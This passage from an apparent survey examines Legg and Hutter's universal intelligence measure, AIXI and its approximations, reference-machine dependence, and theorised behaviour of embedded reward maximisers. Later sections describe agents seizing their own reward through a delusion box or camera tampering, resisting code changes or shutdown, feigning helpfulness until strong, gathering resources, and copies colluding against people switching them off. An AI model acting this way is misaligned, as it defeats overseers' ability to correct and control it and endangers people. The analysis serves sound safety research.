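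AIXI has the highest universal intelligence, but it pursues reward in whichever environment it is in, not intelligence itself. In a chess environment where only wins are rewarded, it will work on its chess and ignore how well it would have done elsewhere, although those other environments make up nearly all of its Υ. Before the first observation, the reward AIXI expects equals its Υ. The two differ afterwards because AIXI gives no weight to environments it has ruled out, while Υ still includes them. Of the three readings of the instruction to maximise, AIXI is the winner under selection, but its utility is not its own Υ. Legg and Hutter do not draw this distinction, but it follows from their definitions.

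### Approximating a score that nobody can compute

No computer can calculate Υ exactly. Suppose the shortest known program for an environment has 40 bits. To show that the environment's complexity is 40, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and no general procedure can tell whether they will ever finish. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason.

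Legg and Hutter did not consider this a fatal objection to a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no computer can check for every regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer a strong definition with imperfect tests. If intelligence is to be a target, though, an agent would actually optimise the imperfect test, which is again a proxy and prone to Goodhart effects.

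Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test and called its score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating complexity by generating random programs and using each one as an environment. If a computer picks the bits of a program at random, each extra bit halves the chance of getting that program, so short programs appear more often without any explicit weighting. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

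Legg and Veness chose BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, as their reference machine and added a ninth instruction that produces random symbols. They allowed each program 1,000 computing steps per round and discarded those that took longer. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acted at random would average zero reward.

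They then tested several learning programs, mostly on 10,000 sampled environments each. The simplest, Freq, ignored its observations and recorded which action had brought the highest average reward. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning which actions bring the most reward in each situation, were more capable. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the scores were in the order Legg and Veness had expected, with random play at the bottom and MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its advantage, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Letting it search further before each move consistently raised its score.

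These results show that a rough version of Υ can rank simple learners sensibly. They are less informative about the abilities people value most, because most of those are useful in environments that take many bits to describe. An environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits can add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's Υ. Deep Blue therefore has a very low score, despite its skill at chess. Hibbard notes that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score.

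Simple environments dominated AIQ less completely. Almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness generated had 10 symbols or fewer, but programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant share. Programs of fewer than five symbols were not very interesting as environments, while many of around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. An agent could evidently do well in such environments without being much like an intelligent person. Legg and Hutter concede that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score especially highly. Legg and Veness mention an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning on another interactive test. They suspect that its randomly structured environments suited algorithms better than people.

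### A bad machine can make AIXI follow any policy

The strongest results on the choice of reference machine are negative, and Hutter himself co-wrote them. An agent's prior is the set of weights it initially gives to possible environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call a prior universal if it gives every computable environment a weight above zero. A prior remains universal when extra weight for one environment is mixed in, and some reference machine corresponds to the new prior. They use this freedom to construct what they call the dogmatic prior.

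1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε, say 0.01.
2. Define a trap environment. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, the trap produces the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. From the agent's first departure onwards, it pays nothing for ever.
3. Give the trap a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. In proportion, AIXI is then 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, sure that it is in the trap.
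4. While AIXI follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same things. Nothing it observes can change the 99%.
5. Departing from the policy earns nothing in the trap and at most 1 outside it, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

AIXI reasons correctly throughout. It doesn't experiment because it is almost certain that experimenting would be ruinous, and without experimenting it can't discover that this belief is wrong. Leike and Hutter compare the policy to an ideology sustained by fear of hell.

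In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. Similarly, when AIXI has to choose repeatedly between levers with unknown rewards, such a prior can keep it forever on any lever that gives some reward. However, AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences if it maximises only its next reward, because the prospect of later punishment then has no effect on its choices.

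By making ε small enough, Leike and Hutter can get AIXI to imitate the chosen policy so closely that the two earn almost the same reward in every environment, including environments that no computer could simulate. They draw two conclusions about Υ:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. To achieve this, choose a policy that scores terribly on the second machine and give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy.
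- Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own machine, so if its prior makes it behave almost exactly like "do nothing", then "do nothing" must score almost as well.

The highest possible score on a machine of this kind may be modest. Leike and Hutter use a simpler construction to push scores towards 0 and 1. They find the first action of an ordinary AIXI, say left, and define an environment in which starting with left leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and any other start leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI and every other agent that starts with left score less than 0.001. All other agents score more than 0.999, including one that just repeats the same action for ever.

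Hibbard had constructed something similar seven years earlier. His machine runs one chosen environment when given the one-bit program "1", and requires a long string of zeros before every other program. The chosen environment has a weight of ½, and all the others together have almost none (the weights in Υ need not add up to 1). An agent's intelligence is then little more than half its reward in the chosen environment. Hibbard also saw that this environment could punish whatever AIXI does in its first n steps, so that another agent could outscore AIXI.

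### High scores from a table

Leike and Hutter also prove that, on any given machine, a computable agent using only a finite lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Their version of Υ discounts later rewards, so after enough steps the remaining rewards hardly affect the score. The table therefore only needs to list AIXI's actions for the early steps, and the agent can do anything afterwards.

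The size of the table depends on the discount. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the rewards after the seventh step make up less than 1% of the total. With two possible observations per step, a table of 127 entries covers every situation that can arise by then. If each step counts 95% as much as the one before, the table has to cover 90 steps and needs about 10^27 entries. The theorem establishes that the right table exists, but since AIXI is incomputable, there is no general method for filling it in.

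The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine, which answers every question from a vast list, to argue that good behaviour does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that any agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability they want to measure, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. This position is consistent for engineers who want useful machines, but it is harder to accept for the table with 127 entries, which could score almost perfectly on the measure and stop responding sensibly after seven steps.

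### Whether a natural machine would settle the matter

One could object that nobody would use such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and they hope their results will guide the search for a natural one. That search has not gone well. Markus Müller tried to give each universal machine a probability based on how short a program the other machines need to simulate it. He hoped the probabilities would settle into a stable distribution that would identify the simplest machines, but no such distribution exists. Leike and Hutter describe his work as remarkable but unsuccessful.

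Another proposal is to start from some ordinary machine and accept others only if short compilers can translate between them in both directions. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the ordinary machine. Judging by the compiler lengths they list, a limit on length would also exclude only dogmas that take a long time to state, and could easily admit simple ones. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01 and 20 when ε is one in a million. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and ε. For a policy as simple as "do nothing", that takes little more than describing the ordinary machine alone.

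The limit on compiler length would work better against another of their constructions, the indifference prior, which applies to agents that care about only a fixed number of steps, m. Its machine first reads m random bits, which determine whether to swap the agent's two possible actions at each step. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference and every policy has the maximum score. The compiler that runs the ordinary machine on this one needs m bits. If the agent cares about a million steps, a rule against long compilers would exclude this machine.

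Legg and Veness offer some evidence that natural reference machines rank agents sensibly. BF was the first and only one they tried, and its rankings made sense. The results stayed qualitatively the same when they changed the number of symbols, reversed the order of observation and reward, or gave programs more time to run. They found this hopeful but describe it as a single data point. The evidence also comes only from agents that nobody had designed to score well on BF. Legg and Veness expect that, on a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, which makes lists easy to describe, the quickest way to raise an agent's score would be to improve its handling of lists. Someone optimising hard for one machine would exploit peculiarities that a comparison of five or six ordinary learners has no chance of revealing.

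They also expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score highly on any machine if the agents can first practise on sample environments. The later theorems cast some doubt on this, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior won't explore, at least while its policy still earns some reward, and so may not benefit from practice.

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to collect rewards early, while it still knows little, so it relies heavily on its prior. Their modified agent, BayesExp, explores enough that its average performance approaches the best available whatever the machine. But it does so by taking exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap where the rewards are poor but the best policy is simple, since it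 is then doing as well as its situation allows.

Hibbard would give up some of the measure's universality instead. He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on their length. The lower limit prevents one tiny program from dominating the score. The upper limit leaves a finite number of environments, so designers could give the complex ones more weight. He would also use numerical actions and observations, because much of the physical world varies smoothly and agents can then learn from similar cases. These suggestions are sensible, but designers still have to choose the environments and their weights, though they do so openly. Hibbard acknowledges this when he writes that a useful measure depends on how its weights abstract from our world.

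Two more radical proposals dispense with these weights. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the problem to a separation between the machine on which an agent runs and the reality that determines whether it succeeds. He describes the agent and its surroundings as parts of one system, and ranks sets of rules by their "weakness", roughly the number of tasks each set can complete. A computer can calculate weakness when the system has finitely many basic parts, and Bennett proves that maximising weakness maximises intelligence as he defines it. But counting tasks requires a vocabulary for describing them, and a vocabulary that divides one kind of task into many will favour agents that are good at that kind. The choice of machine may therefore reappear as a choice of vocabulary, although Bennett regards his measure as objective.

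Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares two agents by holding an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more there. No single environment can be allowed to decide the result, because any agent's total in a fully predictable environment can be matched by another agent that replays its moves and ignores everything it observes. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that with finitely many voters, any voting rule meeting a few reasonable conditions gives one voter all the power. With infinitely many voters, fairer rules exist. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, which specifies which groups of environments are large enough to win. Many ultrafilters give fair rules, but nobody can write down a concrete example of one, so Alexander's method also leaves the choice of ultrafilter open.

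### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Even with an ideal reference machine, the preference for simplicity would still need to be justified. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Simplicity and complexity exist side by side, since elementary particles make up galaxies and organic molecules make up mammals. They add that people differ enormously in what they call simple.

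Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can be useful in machine learning. They cite Sterkenburg's recent argument that preferring simple hypotheses is a good way to learn reliably and doesn't assume the truth is simple. This supports using Occam's razor in an agent, but not giving simple environments most of the weight in a test. Hibbard makes the related point that when an agent tries to explain what it has seen, programs are possible answers, and shorter answers are better. In Υ, programs are the questions, and longer questions are often harder, so one could argue that they should count for more.

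Giving all environments equal weight also fails, as Hibbard shows for a finite version of the measure. Suppose the task is to predict three coin tosses and all eight possible sequences have equal weight. After two heads, the third toss is heads in one sequence and tails in another, so the past is useless and every method of guessing averages 1.5 correct answers. Hibbard proves a general version for environments that have a finite number of states and never return to the same one. For every environment that gives a certain reward at a certain point, there are others that are identical except that they give a different reward there. If environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent earns the same average reward, so all agents are equally intelligent by this measure. The result is related to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all optimisation methods perform equally well when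 averaged over all finite problems.

Legg and Hutter can reply that the theorem does not affect Υ, because Υ weights environments unequally. But Hibbard's result shows that any useful measure must favour environments where the past helps predict the future. The weights must also eventually shrink towards zero, because there are infinitely many environments. Neither fact establishes that complexity should determine the order of the weights, or that each extra bit of complexity should halve the weight. Legg and Hutter's remaining argument is that people generally consider it intelligent to use Occam's razor. That is a reasonable basis for a definition, but it means the weights partly reflect human opinion.

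If some policies were worse than others under any weights, they could be ruled out before the weights were chosen. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theorists nearly all agree on eliminating dominated actions, those for which some alternative does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Choosing among the rest is harder, and they hold that there is no single best way to do it. Leike and Hutter prove that when the list contains all computable environments, no policy is dominated, because for any two that differ, some environment rewards one and punishes the other from the point where their actions first differ. Together, these two works imply that the ranking of policies depends entirely on the weights. The alternative is to narrow the list of environments, for instance by tying the measure to a stated goal, which somebody then has to choose.

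### Raising the score by changing the machine

The theorems compare fixed agents on fixed machines, but they also imply a problem for an agent whose utility is its own Υ, a case none of the works above considers. If the agent can influence which reference machine is used, it can raise its score without becoming more able. Agent B's score rises from 0.156 to 0.266 when the program lengths are swapped, even though its behaviour stays the same. With the heaven-and-hell environment, a change of machine could raise an agent's score from near 0 to above 0.999. Becoming more able usually requires better algorithms or more experience.

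Whether this route is open depends on how the designers specify the target. If the agent's utility refers to one particular machine by its full description, the agent gains nothing by persuading everybody to adopt a different one, because it still judges the result by the original. If the utility refers to "the score on the standard machine", the standard is part of the world and the agent has a reason to change it. It could edit the file that defines the machine or lobby the committee that maintains the standard. Lobbying would steer other people's choices, which is the second effect on the checklist. It would leave every reward and observation genuine, unlike tampering with the agent's own inputs.

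Fixing the machine therefore closes one loophole, but it also makes the machine's biases permanent. The agent would focus on environments that happen to have short programs on that machine. If the designers later decided they had chosen badly, the agent would have a reason to resist correction, because switching to a different target would make it do worse on the current one.

### Other beings in the formula

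Υ has no term for anyone other than the agent. People and animals are part of the environment, which affects the score only through the observations and rewards the agent receives. Legg and Hutter define an environment solely by the probabilities of those observations and rewards, given what has happened so far. Two worlds with the same probabilities are therefore the same environment, even if people flourish in one and suffer out of the agent's sight in the other.

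For every environment that rewards an agent for helping someone, there is another, with a program only slightly longer, that reverses the rewards and so rewards harming that person. In Legg and Veness's test the two have exactly the same probability, because a single random bit determines the sign of the rewards. An agent needs to be good at both to score highly, so a high score does not imply kindness, even though many environments reward it. Whether the agent takes people's resources, restricts their choices, uses them as material or removes them depends on what its actual environment rewards.

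## What a maximiser of universal intelligence does when it is part of the world

The formula for Υ treats an agent's policy as fixed. The environment can send the agent any observations and rewards, but it can't change the rule by which the agent responds to them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI, the agent with the highest Υ, to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

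A real machine has no such separation. Its rewards arrive through sensors and wires that it may be able to reach. Its program is stored in memory that its owners or the machine itself can rewrite, and its processors need electricity. Researchers call an agent that is part of the world "embedded".

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divided the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, which stands for any means by which an agent can change what its sensors report. A robot that could tape a photograph over its camera would have a crude delusion box. Everything the inner environment sends to the agent passes through the box. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box passes everything on unaltered until the agent changes that program.

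Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four plan as AIXI does and differ mainly in what they value.

- The reward agent values the reward number contained in each observation. AIXI is an example.
- The goal agent values reaching a particular goal, the sooner the better, and judges from its observations whether it has done so.
- The prediction agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
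- The knowledge agent values ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant time.

The reward agent can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which generously assumes that a world without a box pays the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

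P > P × r + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects half the maximum reward (r = 0.5) will use the box once P exceeds 0.67. An agent that already expects 0.9 has less to gain, so P may have to reach 0.91. The real thresholds could be much lower. If the agent can program the box while doing its ordinary work, and loses nothing by trying when there is no box, any P above zero is enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently sure of the box, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never do so.

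The goal agent values success half as much for each step of delay. Suppose a run of 10 observations would satisfy its goal, and producing them by real work takes 15 steps. The box is worth at least P × 2^(−10) and real work is worth 2^(−15), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(−5), or about 3%. The longer the real work takes, the less confident in the box the agent needs to be.

The prediction agent makes roughly −log₂ w mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis of weight w, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight. It can learn that some box exists with fewer mistakes than it needs to learn exactly which world it is in. If all the worlds with boxes have a combined weight of 2^(−10), and the actual world has a weight of 2^(−1000), the agent makes about 10 mistakes before it learns that a box exists and about 1,000 before it identifies its world. Once the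 agent believes that the box exists, it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as endless zeros.

Only the knowledge agent has little use for the box. Observations it has programmed itself can't help it work out which of the many worlds with boxes it inhabits, so it learns more from the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version that already knows how its environment will respond, and expect a learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended. This leaves open how it would treat anyone it was studying.

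The reward agent needs the box only to change its reward number, so it still sees the world accurately, whereas the goal and prediction agents have to replace their observations and can no longer observe the world. This difference matters for safety. Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent's behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason.

None of this counts as a failure under Υ. A world with a delusion box is an environment, and Υ includes it if a computer can simulate it. At least in the version of Υ that discounts later rewards, an agent that uses the box earns more there than one that doesn't, and so has a higher score. This inference from the definitions means that the measure gives higher scores to agents that would seize control of their own rewards.

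### From collecting reward to staying in existence

The box supplies reward only while the agent is there to program it. Ring and Orseau therefore also considered agents whose code is part of the inner environment, where the world can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

In a simple case they analysed, the agent's code can be only the original or that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to report zeros. The box can change the reward number without hiding the true reward, so the agent stays well informed. As long as its code is the original, an agent that acts optimally sets the box to 1 and receives 1. If something turns it into the simpleton, it receives 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also how the survival agent is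 scored. Two agents that plan in the same way and have the same scores will choose the same actions. Once the box is set to 1, nothing in the outside world can increase the agent's reward, and only the loss of its code can reduce it.

The argument is convincing for this case, but it depends heavily on the replacement program being a simpleton. The reward agent protects its code only to keep the reward coming, so it would have no reason to resist replacement by a program that also kept the box at 1. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. They consider it reasonable to assume, but do not prove, that learning agents in the real world would behave much like the ideal agent in their example.

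When it can lose its code, the prediction agent also comes to resemble the survival agent, but it faces a dilemma. It needs information about the world to avoid danger, and gathering that information means making prediction errors. The knowledge agent protects its code too, since it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone does not achieve its goal. The survival agent becomes timid, because if an action has led to the temporary deletion of its code, it eventually stops trying that action for good and never finds out whether the danger has passed.

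An agent whose utility is its own Υ would behave differently again, though Ring and Orseau do not discuss this case. Since Υ covers all environments, the agent could not raise it by reporting false rewards to itself. Damage to its program would lower Υ, so the agent would still have a reason to resist interference, but it would welcome any change that made it more capable.

### How people figure in the agent's plans

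A reward agent has a reason to do whatever its designers reward until it controls its own reward. After that, it no longer needs their approval, but people still matter to it because they could threaten its code or its reward, and perhaps because they could maintain it.

The agent always gains from protecting its code better, but each improvement adds less to its expected reward than the last. Suppose it looks 100 steps ahead, gives itself a reward of 1 at each step, and faces a constant risk of losing its code for good. If the risk is 1% per step, it can expect a total reward of about 63. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises the total to 95, and reducing it to 0.01% raises it to 99.5.

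This gives the agent a reason to take resources, since backups, guards and spare power supplies all use energy and materials. It has no reason to stop until the next precaution would add more risk than it removes. Ring and Orseau's discussion of the goal agent suggests how the other effects on the checklist might arise. They write that this agent might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to reach a state safe enough to use the box. Hiding might do people little harm. Negotiating would steer their choices and could include deceiving them, while eliminating threats would remove them as obstacles. The agent has no special reason to use people as material, but nothing in its goal protects them if their bodies or labour are useful.

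The agent's choice of method depends on how dangerous people are to it. In the example, an attack that raised its risk of deletion from 0.1% to 1% would lower its expected reward by about 32 points. A weak agent therefore has good reason to avoid attention, and even to be helpful. This restraint would disappear if the agent became strong enough to attack safely.

### Whether an advanced agent would interfere with its reward

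In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion without giving the agent a delusion box at the start. They imagine a magic display that shows how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to raise the number on the display, but the agent's reward is whatever number the camera sees. The argument has six premises.

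1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do. It will therefore consider both the idea that its reward depends on the display and the idea that it depends on the camera.
2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and will probably act rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
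4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply, for instance by holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it. Lasting control over its own reward is probably achievable in this sense.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win, including a contest with people over the reward.

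The second and fourth premises are strong together. Suppose the display normally shows 0.5, the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and it has 1,000 steps left. The agent might lose half a point by holding up the paper, if the distraction ruins one step of work. If the camera hypothesis is true, the discovery lets the agent gain an extra half point on each of the remaining 999 steps, so the expected gain is about 250 points. Ordinary training can't show beforehand which hypothesis is true, because the camera and the display agree whenever nobody interferes.

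Once the agent has learned that the camera determines its reward, it will try to control the camera for as long as possible. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would require removing people's ability to interfere, perhaps by force, and that the agent would compete with people for energy to make its position more secure. They accept that nearly all the premises can be disputed or perhaps avoided. For example, the fourth premise fails if the first attempt at tampering leads to permanent shutdown. The argument depends most on the last two premises, because without them the agent might try to control its reward and fail.

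In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner rejects an assumption behind the whole argument. In common training methods, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it, but it need not make the system want reward. Suppose developers reward a robot for putting away rubbish, and the building also contains a button that delivers an enormous reward. If the robot never presses the button during training, training never strengthens any tendency to press it. A robot that cared about tidiness and understood the button could even avoid it, as people avoid a drug they expect to change what they care about.

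This is a good objection to assuming that every system trained with rewards will pursue reward. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which chooses its actions by calculating expected reward. How far it applies to present systems depends on how closely training makes them resemble AIXI, which only experiments can show.

In *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposes a different design, in which the agent first infers a model of the environment from its observations and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Such an agent would infer that the sheet of paper had changed only the camera's view, and would gain no utility from it. But its designers have to specify in advance which features of the learned model matter, so they have to make assumptions about what the environment contains. Hibbard acknowledges that the method won't work in arbitrary environments, though he expects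 it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. Restricting the environments in this way also means giving up Υ as the target. The agent could still have reason to resist being switched off if it expected the world to go worse, by its own standard, without it.

### Whether most goals lead to seeking power

The arguments so far concern agents that pursue reward. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued existence. Turner, Smith and colleagues prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

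Suppose that an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that cares only about its final state will avoid shutdown in the other 18. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments. If one action can lead to everything another can and more, up to a relabelling of states, the first action is optimal for at least half the rearrangements of any reward function, with suitable allowances for ties and for how the agent values the future.

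The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in an environment it fully understands. They also count possible reward functions, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. Training could produce the unusual goals for which shutdown is best, or it could produce the common goals even more often than the count suggests.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines the general claim by asking what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no similar tendency to acquire resources, improve itself or preserve itself, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise finds some truth in instrumental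 convergence but argues that it may not predict much, because one often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

These criticisms are persuasive for agents with unknown goals, but they give little reassurance about a maximiser of Υ. Its goal is reward, so there is no need to average over random desires. If it can set its reward to the maximum, shutdown is about the worst thing that can happen to it. That is the reason to expect it to protect itself, and it would hold even if most goals did not lead to self-protection.

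### Curiosity as another source of power-seeking

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents also seek power out of curiosity, even when power does not immediately increase their reward. They ran no experiments, so the claim depends on their derivation.

The derivation uses empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's choice of actions can determine its future states. In a predictable building, an agent that can reach any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can reach only two has 1 bit. In complex environments researchers can seldom calculate empowerment exactly. They instead train a model to guess from the outcome which actions the agent took. This gives an estimate called variational empowerment:

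variational empowerment = empowerment − the model's error.

The error is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and the estimate is never too high.

Hayashi and Takahashi apply this to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour and plans only one step ahead. They equate the model's error with how far Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions differs from the optimal policy. As Self-AIXI learns, this difference shrinks towards zero, and variational empowerment rises to its maximum. They conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to match, also maximises empowerment.

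The conclusion doesn't follow, because the model's error can fall without the agent gaining any power. Suppose the agent is in the part of the building with two reachable rooms, and the model's error is 0.4 bits. The estimate is then 0.6 bits. If the error falls to zero, the estimate rises to 1 bit, but the agent can still reach only two rooms. Power-seeking would mean moving to the part with eight rooms. Reducing the error gives the agent no reason to move, because the error can reach zero in either part.

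It is also doubtful that the model in the estimate can stand in for a policy, because the model works backwards from an outcome to the actions behind it, whereas a policy works forwards from the past to the next action. Hayashi and Takahashi add the crucial term to Self-AIXI's original objective themselves, and they note that it can drop out of the agent's choice of action when the optimal policy is deterministic. Even Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI is uncertain. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a condition adapted from the convergence proof fails for standard mixtures of hypotheses weighted by simplicity.

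An agent built to maximise empowerment would of course prefer eight rooms to two when the rewards were equal, as in Hayashi and Takahashi's main illustration, but they have not shown that AIXI is such an agent. They also warn that an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity might seek power. That is plausible, but the older explanation already covers it, since laboratories and telescopes require resources.

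### Universal agents that model themselves

AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world, so its world model does not explain them. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct fix, an agent they call joint AIXI. It predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence, so each of its actions is evidence about what kind of world it is in.

Joint AIXI has trouble learning because its own computations are more complex than any hypothesis it considers, so none describes its behaviour correctly. Wyeth and Hutter test it on perhaps the simplest possible environment, where choosing 1 earns a reward of 1 and choosing 0 earns 0. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct series of rewards falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary beliefs do not have this problem. Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 lets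 it learn any deterministic environment. However, both results allow an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know how well joint AIXI learns when it chooses its own.

They prefer an earlier design, reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. This lets the agent consider worlds containing agents as complex as itself. The design still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program.

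Joint and reflective AIXI correct AIXI's model of the world but still maximise reward, so they would still have a reason to use a delusion box. An agent that understands that its program is part of the world may also be better at protecting that program. Both points are inferences, since Wyeth and Hutter focus on learning.

Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter and Agüera y Arcas, focus more on how embedded agents interact. Each of their agents holds beliefs about whole universes, including its own behaviour and that of other agents. They claim that such agents can cooperate where ordinary agents would not.

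The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating against an opponent whose choice is independent, but it earns 1 point less against an exact copy, which will make the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its opponent's should therefore cooperate if it is more than 50% sure that the opponent is a copy.

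Meulemans and colleagues then let two copies play repeatedly without telling them that they are copies. Each agent cares only about the current round, and each round in which both do the same thing makes it more confident that they are alike. Let α be the probability that each initially gives to facing a copy, and m the prior probability that an independently chosen policy would always defect against a defector. The two eventually cooperate if

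α > m/(1 + m),

and otherwise they defect for ever. If m is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09. Agents that start with α = 0.2 will defect for a while and then switch to cooperation, while agents that start with α = 0.05 will never cooperate, although they are identical.

Cooperation therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high α, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior based on simplicity always creates some link between an agent's policy and its environment. But that link may be too weak to raise α above the threshold, and the length of a description again depends on the reference machine.

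Two of their other results limit the claim further. In a more general setting, where agents also have to learn how rewards work, ordinary agents can reach the same cooperation by falsely believing that their environment copies whatever they do, since nothing they observe contradicts this belief. Any combination of deterministic policies can also be an equilibrium in this setting, given suitable beliefs, such as those of an agent with a dogmatic prior. Learning to predict one another accurately therefore does not guarantee cooperation.

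People would benefit from this kind of cooperation only if the agent took its own choices as evidence about theirs. That seems unlikely for an agent that reasons very differently from people, though Meulemans and colleagues suggest that unrelated agents may arrive at similar strategies for similar problems. Copies of an agent have much more in common, so if each had a reason to avoid being switched off, taking their own choices as evidence about the others' could lead them to cooperate against the people trying to switch them off.

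## Prediction and compression scores

Nobody can compute Υ, and it depends on rewards that somebody has to supply in every environment. A prediction score has neither drawback, because it requires only a record of what happened and the probabilities a system gave beforehand. Designers don't have to specify a goal. The same score measures how well the system can compress data, and some researchers treat it as a measure of intelligence.

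### Why prediction and compression are one task

The usual penalty for a prediction is log loss. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the penalty is −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is ½, 2 bits when p is ¼, and 6.6 bits when p is 1%.

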